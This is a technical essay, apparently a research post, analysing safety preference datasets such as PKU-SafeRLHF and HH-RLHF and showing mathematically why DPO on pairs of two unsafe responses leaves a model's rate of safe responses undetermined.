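HH-RLHF has about 160,000 annotated samples in two parts. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models and picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, so the response they picked is the one to avoid.

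### An audit of the pairs

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) checked how many pairs in these datasets have a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. It used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The first three percentages below come from the paper, and the last three follow by subtraction.

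| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Kept (chosen safe, rejected unsafe) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rejected response is unsafe in 97.9% of pairs. In 16.0% of all pairs, the rejected response is unsafe but the chosen one is safe, which leaves 81.9% where both are unsafe. This assumes that Kumar and colleagues filtered pairs only by the two safety tests. If they also removed pairs for other reasons, the share would be a little lower, but no lower than 80.1%, because at most 2.1% of pairs have a safe rejected response.

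By Kumar and colleagues' figures, only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. In the other pairs with an unsafe chosen response, the rejected one is unsafe too, and the label may well be correct about which is less harmful. Their description of the safety labels as "effectively inverted" is therefore too strong. They illustrate it with a pair in which the chosen response helps someone hide a licence plate and the rejected one doesn't.

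Most pairs in HH-RLHF contain two safe responses, and the preference often concerns something other than safety. When a user asked for a senator's home address, the annotator preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal. Neither response reveals the address, but training on the pair would still make refusals less likely.

### Would the dataset's own labels give the same answer?

The audit, in which 90% of responses were unsafe, is probably not typical. Ji and colleagues don't give a count of both-unsafe pairs, but we can estimate one from their tests of several moderation tools against their annotators' labels. OpenAI's tool caught 5% of the unsafe responses, wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones and was right 53% of the time overall. These numbers are consistent only if about 49% of the test responses were unsafe. The results for Llama Guard imply 46%.

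We also need the share of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used an earlier release of the dataset, in which 51,166 of over 300,000 pairs were of this kind, or at most 17%. If the later release has the same share, both responses are unsafe in about 41% of its pairs by the dataset's own labels, which is half the audit's figure. The estimate is rough because it combines two releases and assumes that the moderation test set is representative.

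Part of the gap may come from the choice of pairs. PKU-Alignment's *Towards Safety Alignment of Text2Video Generation*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 83,400 pairs for PKU-SafeRLHF, almost twice as many as Kumar and colleagues audited. Kumar and colleagues don't specify which part they used. Only 1.8% of their pairs have two safe responses, compared with a rough estimate of 42% for the full release. If they started from a version without the both-safe pairs, it would have contained about 48,000 pairs, roughly 70% of them both-unsafe even by the original labels. This is a guess, but it would explain much of the gap.

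The judge could account for the rest, perhaps because it applied a lower threshold within each category. Its safety policy covers only dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, which is narrower than Ji and colleagues' 19 categories, so the list of harms doesn't explain why it flagged more responses as unsafe.

Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge labelled a response safe that the humans considered unsafe. If the judge made errors at the same rates in the audit, the true share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF would be about 84% instead of 82%. But the 200 responses were models' answers to other test prompts, and the annotators were two of the paper's three authors. The check shows that the judge's labels mostly match those authors' standard,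 which may differ from the one Ji and colleagues' annotators used.

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, ran a range of automatic judges on 180 items from this dataset, and their agreement with the original labels ranged from 47% to 93%. ShieldGemma 9B scored lowest and also missed all 50 successful attacks in another of their tests, so it is clearly too lenient. But even with the same simple prompting method, Llama-3-70B agreed with the labels on 66% of the items and GPT-OSS-20B on 90%. An audit with a different judge could plausibly have produced a figure tens of percentage points away from 82%.

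### How much do the prompts matter?

The gap between 82% and 5% comes mostly from different prompts and models, and neither figure is a general rate for preference data. Ji and colleagues deliberately collected harmful prompts and gave them to models without safety training. Much of HH-RLHF is ordinary conversation, where an unsafe response would be strange.

But unsafe responses in HH-RLHF tend to occur in the same pairs. About 9.7% of its audited responses are unsafe. If these were scattered at random, fewer than 1% of pairs would contain two, but the actual share is 4.8%, about five times as high, presumably because some prompts tend to draw out unsafe responses. When a pair contains any unsafe response, there is a one-in-three chance that both are unsafe. A developer who wants to know whether a dataset can teach safe behaviour on dangerous prompts should therefore count both-unsafe pairs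 on those prompts alone, rather than rely on the average across all prompts.

### What training on the filtered pairs achieved

Kumar and colleagues combined the pairs they kept into a dataset of 10,931 and trained on about 7,400 of them. They started from three models whose safety behaviour other developers had removed. The table shows the average rate of harmful responses on three sets of dangerous prompts that weren't in the training data.

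| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 92% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 38% | 13% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 74% | 10% | 3% |

Staged-Competence is Kumar and colleagues' own training method. It compares the model's initial response to each prompt with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair, and treats the pair as easy if the initial response is closer to the safe one. Training then moves from easy to hard pairs in three stages, and the model from each stage becomes the reference policy for the next.

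Changing the reference policy affects the training target. If each stage had the same rewards and reached its regularised optimum, it would multiply the probability of every response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to normalisation. Three stages at $\beta = 0.1$ would then be equivalent to a single stage at about 0.033. This is only an analogy, because each stage uses a different third of the data, but it suggests that part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model. However, training without stages, while still introducing harder pairs gradually, gave an average reduction of 9.7 points compared with standard DPO, against 13.6 for the full method.

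The models remained easier to attack than these averages suggest. One attack makes the model continue from the first 20 tokens of a harmful response. It succeeded against Qwen3-8B 60% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence. All three models still refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests.

These are good results for such a small dataset, but they don't show how much the filtering helped, because Kumar and colleagues never trained on the unfiltered pairs. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) made that comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on increasing numbers of original pairs and on filtered pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. Then they attacked the model with refusal suppression, which tries to stop a model from refusing. The filtered pairs gave stronger protection. Adding more original pairs also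 helped, but that improvement may come mainly from the pairs that include a safe response.

Having one safe and one unsafe response in every pair isn't enough by itself, either. Kumar and colleagues built a second dataset from BeaverTails, an older collection from the same group as PKU-SafeRLHF. BeaverTails has several responses to each prompt, so they used its original labels to match safe responses with unsafe ones, producing 45,175 pairs. After standard DPO on this larger dataset, LLaMA-3-8B still gave harmful responses 72% of the time and Qwen3-8B 58%.

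Kumar and colleagues suspect noisy labels, and this seems likely. The trained models ranked the safe response higher in only about 63% of held-out pairs, compared with nearly 90% for the first dataset. If the original annotators were more lenient than GPT-4o-mini, some of the "safe" responses would be harmful, and some pairs labelled as mixed would contain two unsafe responses. The prompts also differ, though. The pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, with almost ten pairs per prompt.

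### Do experts prefer safer responses?

The problem may be that crowdworkers are poor judges of safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries, who have more relevant expertise. The clinicians compared 13 language models' responses to medical questions without knowing which model had written each one. They also rated responses from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure. Of the 26,804 comparisons, 5,168 had complete enough data to check a clinician's choice against the same clinician's ratings of both responses.

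| | Chosen response rated higher | Equal | Chosen response rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of comparisons the chosen response was no more harmless than the rejected one. In 19.8% it had no advantage on any safety-related criterion. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

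The table also shows that when the two harmlessness ratings differed, the clinician chose the more harmless response 93% of the time. But the ratings were often tied, so harmlessness didn't decide the choice. Tied responses may both be excellent or both be dangerous, and the preference looks the same in either case. Elhassan and colleagues don't report how many ties were between two failing responses, so we can't get a both-unsafe rate from their study.

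They also tried to predict the choices from different features. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings alone gave a goodness of fit of 0.551, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness seems to be more than that, since a medical answer that leaves out a warning can be dangerous. The two groups also overlap heavily, because otherwise the combined fit would be much higher. Still, a reward learned from these choices would presumably favour longer and clearer responses as well as safer ones.

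Comparisons between whole models support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because the models answered different mixes of questions, and some models had much harder cases than others. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%.

The most extreme results come from questions about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Of 1,226 responses, 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If we draw pairs from these responses, at least 80% of the pairs must contain two failures, even if the failures are spread as evenly as possible. Most of the failures were in accuracy, because the models misread the recordings. A model can always refuse a dangerous request, but answering an ECG question well takes a skill that these models lacked, so sampling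 more responses might never produce a good answer.

### How many samples does a safe response take?

For a given prompt, the chance that $n$ independent samples are all unsafe is $(1-s)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one safe response, a developer therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - s)},$$

which is roughly $3/s$ when $s$ is small.

| Safe mass | Two samples both unsafe | One safe, one unsafe | Samples for a 95% chance of a safe response |
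|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 29 |
| 2% | 96% | 4% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2,995 |

The reference policy in the running example has a safe mass of 2%, so it needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of producing C or D at least once. D alone has a probability of 0.5% and needs 598. Generating 149 responses to one prompt is affordable, but paying people to read that many for each of thousands of prompts is much less so.

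Ji and colleagues sampled eleven responses for each comparison. If each response had a 2% chance of being safe, at least one of the eleven would be safe 20% of the time. With a 10% chance, this rises to 69%. They then kept only two responses, choosing the second for its difference from the first rather than for safety. Some of their both-unsafe pairs may therefore come from prompts where the model produced a safe response that annotators never saw.

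In the audit of PKU-SafeRLHF, 81.9% of pairs were both-unsafe and 16.3% had one response of each kind. These figures are close to the row for 10%, but they don't show whether the safe mass was similar across prompts. If it was about 10% on every prompt, 29 samples would usually be enough. If instead half of the prompts had a safe mass of 20% and the other half had practically none, two samples would both be unsafe 82% of the time, with one of each kind 16% of the time and two safe responses 2% of the time, which fits the audit even better. Then 14 samples would usually be enough for the first half of the prompts, but for the other half, annotators would see only unsafe responses at any practical number of samples.

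## What can be learned from comparing only unsafe responses?

For some dangerous prompts, annotators may see only responses like A and B. With enough of these comparisons, a developer can learn how likely B should be relative to A. But the comparisons contain no information about how often the model should give either response, and the model's safety depends on that frequency.

### One ratio and nothing else

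Suppose annotators compare A with B an unlimited number of times and pick B 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The DPO loss is lowest when the reward gap that the policy implies equals the true gap of 1:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(B)}{0.38} - \log\frac{\pi(A)}{0.60}\right] = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.38}{0.60}\, e^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the best ratio is about 1.72. Let $u$ be the total probability of A and B, and let $q$ be B's share of that total. Then $\pi(B) = uq$ and $\pi(A) = u(1-q)$, so $u$ cancels and the ratio is $q/(1-q)$. Training therefore determines $q$, which rises from 39% to 63%. The loss doesn't depend on $u$, or on how C and D divide the remaining probability.

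| Policy | A | B | C | D | Unsafe share | DPO loss on A–B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 98% | 0.693 |
| Safe mass unchanged | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 98% | 0.582 |
| Regularised optimum | 0.272 | 0.468 | 0.136 | 0.124 | 74% | 0.582 |
| Mostly bare refusals | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.949 | 0.050 | 0.1% | 0.582 |
| Mostly safe and helpful | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.050 | 0.949 | 0.1% | 0.582 |

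The last four policies fit the comparisons equally well, although one gives unsafe responses 98% of the time and two do so 0.1% of the time. The loss would stay at 0.582 if we lowered $u$ to get as close as we like to the safe optimum, or raised it until refusals almost disappeared.

Lowering $\beta$ no longer helps when the developer has only A–B comparisons. When the developer knows all four rewards, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the unsafe share of the regularised optimum from 74% to 0.05%. With only A–B comparisons, the same change raises the best ratio of B to A from 1.72 to about 35 but still does not constrain $u$. If B wins every comparison, the loss pushes the ratio towards infinity, and $u$ remains unconstrained.

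RLHF has the same problem in its reward model. A reward model that stores one number per response would learn that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, while C and D would keep their initial rewards of, say, 0. If it stores 0 for A and 1 for B, the regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$ is 98.8% unsafe. If it stores −9 and −8, which fit the comparisons equally well, the optimum is 1% unsafe. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, but here the constant applies only to A and B.

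### Which comparisons would settle it?

Responses can be drawn as points, with a line joining any two that annotators compare. The comparisons determine every reward gap within a connected group but none between groups, so $k$ groups leave $k - 1$ independent gaps undetermined.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Connected groups | Still undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | Safe mass, and the split between C and D |
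| A–B and C–D | {A, B}, {C, D} | Safe mass |
| A–B and B–C | {A, B, C}, {D} | D's probability |
| A–B, B–C and C–D | {A, B, C, D} | Nothing |

The second row seems the most important in practice. Even perfect labels on many both-unsafe and both-safe pairs provide no information about how often the model should be safe, because only a pair with one safe and one unsafe response connects the two groups. In Kumar and colleagues' audit of PKU-SafeRLHF, about 16% of the pairs were of this mixed kind.

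In the last row, annotators never compare A with D, but the gap between them follows by addition (1 + 2 + 1 = 4). The regularised optimum is then the only policy that minimises the loss, if there are enough Bradley-Terry labels and the model can represent that policy.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) works out the requirement on the data when the developer draws both candidates from some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Every comparison fixes the ratio of two probabilities, and DPO is sure to reach the optimum $\pi^*$ only if

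$$\sup_{y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(y \mid x)} < \infty.$$

The source of the candidates must give nonzero probability to every response that the optimal policy would give. D has to appear in some comparison, but it need not come from the optimal policy.

A model that gives every string some probability satisfies this condition easily when the labels are unlimited. With limited labels, the rewards of rare responses are hard to estimate. By the usual large-sample formula, a thousand comparisons between samples from the reference policy would estimate B's reward relative to A's with a standard error of about 0.1. The standard error would be about 0.7 for C and 1.8 for D. The estimate for D, the response that matters most, would be the least certain because D would appear in only about ten informative comparisons. Many datasets have just one or a few comparisons per prompt, far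 fewer than a thousand.

### How the samples shape the solution

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves a general version of the A–B result. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all compared responses by the same factor and distributing the remaining probability over the other responses in any way gives another policy that minimises it. The paper calls this a possible "blind spot", because the trained policy may behave well on the kinds of response in the dataset and badly elsewhere.

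The paper also derives what a single gradient step does to a response. To first order, the change in its log-probability is proportional to

$$\text{(how often it appears)} \times \text{(its true win rate} - \text{the win rate the policy implies)},$$

with a further factor for how sensitive the response is to the parameters. At the start of training, the policy implies a win rate of one half for everything. If we assume equal sensitivity, we can work out the first step in the example:

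| Source of the candidates | Push on B | Push on D |
|---|---|---|
| Only A and B, equally often | +0.058 | 0 |
| Reference policy | +0.050 | +0.002 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | −0.038 | +0.073 |

Under the reference policy, D wins 96% of its comparisons and B wins 63%, but B appears so much more often that it is pushed up about 21 times as strongly as D. When all four responses appear equally often, the first step lowers B's probability because B loses most of its comparisons with other responses. The second and third rows have the same optimum, but runs that stop early could produce quite different policies.

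### Does staying close to the reference policy help?

When several policies fit the data, the KL penalty may not favour a sensible one, because the DPO loss contains the reference policy only through the probabilities of compared responses. The loss therefore places no direct limit on the probabilities of other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. A DPO-trained policy can have almost exactly the right implied rewards for both and still put a little probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so it scores infinitely badly on the objective that DPO is meant to optimise.

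To rule this out, DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which means that no policy may give any response more than $C$ times its probability under the reference policy. The loss in penalised reward is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implied reward on the reference policy's responses. In the A-B-C-D example, $C$ is 200 because a policy could always give D, which has a probability of 0.5% under the reference policy. For real responses of several hundred words, $C$ would be so large that the guarantee would be of very little use.

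RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, provided that the reward model's outputs are bounded. It computes the KL penalty on samples from the policy it is training, so the penalty accounts for probability that moves to responses outside the preference data. Song and colleagues add a similar penalty to DPO, using unlabelled samples from the current model. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

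This looks like an improvement for ordinary tasks, but it doesn't solve the problem with A and B. Among policies with the best ratio of B to A, the one closest to the reference policy is 97.7% unsafe. A small reward error can also make the optimal policy much less safe. Suppose a reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C and D 4 points too low. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.32, because C and D make up just 2% of the responses. The regularised optimum for these rewards is 99.4% unsafe, compared with 74% for the true rewards.

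Another approach is to be pessimistic about whatever the data don't cover. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with any target policy that the data cover. Song and colleagues note that the method requires too much computation for large language models. It also works against our purpose, because it lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, which in a dataset of A–B pairs are C and D.

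### A loss that fixes the free number

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, study the same gap under the name "likelihood underdetermination". If training lowers the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response by the same amount, the DPO loss stays the same. They trace this to one part of the loss. With unlimited comparisons between responses from a distribution $\mu$, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

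$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} \,\big\|\, \sigma(\beta[h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)])\big)\Big],$$

where $s(y)$ is the response's average win rate minus one half, and the KL divergence is between two coin flips with the stated probabilities of heads. The first term raises responses that win often and lowers those that lose often. The second keeps the policy near the reference policy, and it needs no preference labels. Standard DPO nevertheless computes it only on the labelled pairs.

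Guo and colleagues restore the second term for all responses. They prove that if an optimum then exists, it multiplies the probabilities of all uncompared responses by the same constant, so these probabilities are no longer arbitrary. Summing over every possible text is impossible, so their practical method, PRO, treats the uncompared responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones. For pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which the hyper response ties with every labelled response.

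PRO does determine the value of $u$. With only A–B pairs, $\beta = 1$ and any setting of PRO's other parameters in this version, the optimum is about 98% unsafe. C and D together form the hyper response, which PRO treats as tied with both A and B, and this tie poorly reflects how good C and D are. At $\beta = 0.1$, with the labelled responses and the hyper response weighted equally, the safe mass would fall from 2% to about 0.5%, because B's win over A raises its probability relative to every other response. PRO therefore works well against arbitrary drift, but it doesn't supply the missing information about C and D.

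PRO also accepts labels that describe each response separately, so a developer could mark both A and B as undesired. However, PRO subtracts the average label before training. In the single-prompt theory, if every response has the same label, all the scores become zero and the optimum is the reference policy.

PRO performs well on ordinary chat data. Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, a general collection of scored responses. With the pairwise version of PRO, the model followed 29.0% of the instructions in the IFEval test, against 19.2% with DPO. It also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 (20.2% against 18.4%, adjusted for length). These results are about general quality, for which staying close to the reference policy is usually reasonable.

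### When the model can't represent the optimum

The argument so far assumes that the policy can be any distribution, in which case extra A–B pairs just add no information about C and D. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that these pairs can do harm when the policy is less flexible. If no permitted policy implies the true rewards, DPO finds the closest approximation, weighting each pair's error by how often annotators compared that pair. The optimum therefore depends on how often each pair was compared, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

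Their example has three responses, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Nothing in it is about safety, but suppose that they are a severe harm, a milder harm and a safe response. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{mild}) \propto e^{\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{safe}) \propto e^{-\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{severe}) \propto 1.$$

If nearly all the comparisons are between the two harmful responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the milder one more likely than the severe one. Raising $\theta$ also makes the safe response less likely, because the same parameter controls its probability. At $\beta = 1$, that probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most comparisons were between the milder harm and the safe response, $\theta$ would become negative and the safe response would become more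 likely.

All three responses start with a probability of one third here, so coverage is about as good as it can be. Good coverage therefore isn't enough for a model with limited flexibility. Gopalan and colleagues stress that RLHF would not have lowered the average reward, but this assumes that its reward model has learned the true rewards, which can't be learned from comparisons between two harmful responses.

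It is hard to say how much this matters for real models. Using one parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction, and a network with billions of parameters could easily rank three responses to one prompt correctly. But a short training run can't separately adjust the enormous number of possible responses to many prompts. If favouring "milder" also makes "refuse" less likely, that side effect will strongly influence training when 80% of the dataset is both-unsafe pairs.

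The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the dataset. The offsets are restricted to changes in reward that, near the reference policy, do not affect the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. However, the offsets exist only for responses in the dataset, so they provide no information about a refusal that is missing from it.

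Using a separate reward model isn't always better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that RLHF, DPO or a version of DPO that uses fresh samples can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

### From less harmful to harmless

The best reply to the argument about A and B is that real models don't store a separate number for every response. A network trained on annotators' preference for a vague recipe over a detailed one might learn to favour less harmful responses in general, and so favour a refusal over both recipes. The parameter changes that raise B above A could then also raise C and D above both.

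Learning from comparisons of only unsafe responses can work in principle. Song and colleagues gave each of 100 artificial responses 16 numerical features and made the reward a weighted sum of them. They then generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response and lowered that of the preferred responses in the data. When the researchers repeated the DPO experiment with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the responses left out of the comparisons, regardless of how good they were.

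The experiment with shared features worked because its design met two conditions. The policy used the same features as the true reward, and the 50 compared responses varied along all 16 of them. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give a general form of the second condition. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the difference between a candidate policy's log-probability for $y$ and the target policy's, after subtracting each one's average over the data. Coverage then means that some constant $C$ satisfies

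$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\Delta(y)^2\big] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\Delta(y)^2\big]$$

for every policy that the model can represent. A policy that is accurate on the data must then also be accurate on the target's responses. With shared features, this can hold even if the target's responses never appear in the data.

For A and B, it fails unless we assume a great deal about the features. Suppose that B is less severe than A, less detailed, and also opens with a warning to be careful. Each of these could be the reason why annotators prefer it:

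- **Severity.** A scores 3, B 2, and C and D both 0. Each point costs 1 in reward.
- **Detail.** A scores 3, B 2, C 0 and D 3, because D is a full answer. Each point again costs 1.
- **Warnings.** Only B has one, and it is worth 1.

| Response | True reward | Inferred from severity | Inferred from detail | Inferred from warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, milder harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
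| C, bare refusal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, safe and helpful | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe share of the optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 99.9% |

All three explanations fit the A–B comparisons perfectly. A model that learns about severity becomes safe and gives D fairly often. One that learns about detail is also safe, but gives bare refusals about 99% of the time. One that learns about warnings keeps giving harmful instructions with a warning at the top.

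More varied pairs could help distinguish between these explanations. If the less harmful response in other prompts' pairs is sometimes more detailed or has no warning, then only severity fits all the pairs. A large both-unsafe dataset probably contains many such pairs, which is a good reason to think the argument about a single prompt overstates the problem.

Some features can't vary in this kind of data, though. If no response in the dataset refuses, any effect of refusing is zero for both responses in every pair and cancels out of the loss. The data would look the same whether annotators liked refusals for being safe or disliked them for being unhelpful. Extrapolating to safe responses also requires assuming that going from mild harm to no harm is worth about as much as going from severe harm to mild harm. This seems plausible for most people's judgements, but no comparison in the dataset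 tests it.

Some experiments suggest that real models generalise beyond the quality of their data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, on pairs in which weak models had written both responses. When the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, where much stronger models had helped write the chosen responses. When they came from a small Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model was worse at GSM8K than the model being trained.

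This is strong evidence that the chosen responses don't have to be better than the model's own. But it concerns general ability, and weak models presumably still get many answers right, so the data still included good answers. The equivalent of having only unsafe responses would be a dataset in which every solution to every problem is wrong, but some are less wrong than others.

Guo and colleagues came closer to that case by removing 99% of the desired responses from HH-RLHF, keeping the undesired ones and training on the individual labels. At first PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. After they strengthened the pull towards the reference policy, it won 57.2%, slightly more than with the full dataset (53.4%). Most prompts had no desired response left, so the model must have generalised from the others or relied on what it had learned before this training.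 But about one in a hundred of the remaining responses was still good and labelled as such, whereas a dataset containing only unsafe responses would have no good examples.

Generalisation may also depend on where the reward is computed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implied rewards with those of an explicit reward model, which adds a small scoring layer on top of the language model's internal representations. The two can share the same data, loss and starting model, but the implied rewards tend to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar kinds of response, because they rely more on superficial cues in the individual words. This is a bad sign for DPO in particular, because a refusal shares few words with either of two harmful recipes. An explicit reward model seems more likely to learn to judge severity, although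 the A–B comparisons don't guarantee this.

A developer can't tell from the loss, or from accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind, which rule a model has learned. If milder responses usually come with a warning, a model that has learned to prefer warnings will do nearly as well on those pairs as one that has learned to prefer milder content. The developer could distinguish the two by testing them on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, even if there were too few such pairs to train on.

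## What does training on such pairs do to a model?

Many different policies fit the comparisons between A and B equally well, so a model's behaviour afterwards depends on how training changes its parameters.

### One gradient step on A and B

Suppose the annotator has picked B. DPO then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(B) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A)\big], \qquad z = \beta\,[h_\theta(B) - h_\theta(A)].$$

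The first term in the brackets raises the probability of B and the second lowers the probability of A. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ scales both changes, where $z$ is the margin, the reward gap that the policy currently implies. The factor starts at 0.5, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The pair therefore has less effect as the model learns it, but its weight never reaches zero. The choices of the 27% of annotators who pick A produce updates in the opposite direction, and the opposing updates cancel at a margin of 1.

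The simplest possible model stores one score per response and converts the scores into probabilities. A step on this pair raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount, and it leaves the scores of C and D alone. Their probabilities still move, because all four must add up to one. At first C and D gain slightly, since A starts out more likely than B and loses more than B gains. Once B overtakes A, they begin to lose. With Bradley-Terry labels, training ends here:

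| | A | B | C | D | Safe mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 2% |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 1.98% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.035% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the trained model almost always gives the milder harmful response, and the total probability it assigns to safe responses is lower than before training by a factor of about 56. The DPO loss allows a much safer policy, but gradient descent on this model doesn't reach it.

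In a real network the responses share parameters, so a step on A and B also changes the scores of C, D and every other text. Three outcomes are then possible:

- B becomes more likely, and training reinforces the milder harm.
- A and B both become less likely, and safe responses gain what they lose.
- A and B both become less likely, and other harmful responses or broken text gain what they lose.

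The margin between B and A can grow by the same amount in all three cases, so neither the loss nor the training accuracy distinguishes them.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Training on a preference for B often makes B less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls.

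Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, blame the shape of the loss. Like Fisch and colleagues, they point out that a policy can minimise the loss on fixed labels just by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. The loss's gradient with respect to that probability contains a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so they conclude that the rejected response comes to dominate training.

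This argument seems incomplete, because training adjusts a network's scores, not its probabilities directly. In the model with one score per response, the factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l)$ cancels, and the pushes on A and B are equal in size. The loss can decrease while both probabilities fall, but something else, such as shared parameters, has to cause the fall.

Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, a deliberately extreme setting. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, and the rejected one fell further. Other text must therefore have become more probable, but they don't identify which text. Any two particular responses of several hundred words have a negligible share of the total probability to begin with, so a fall in their combined probability is weak evidence of how the model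 now behaves.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, offer a more formal explanation. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a sum over only the set $S$ of sampled responses:

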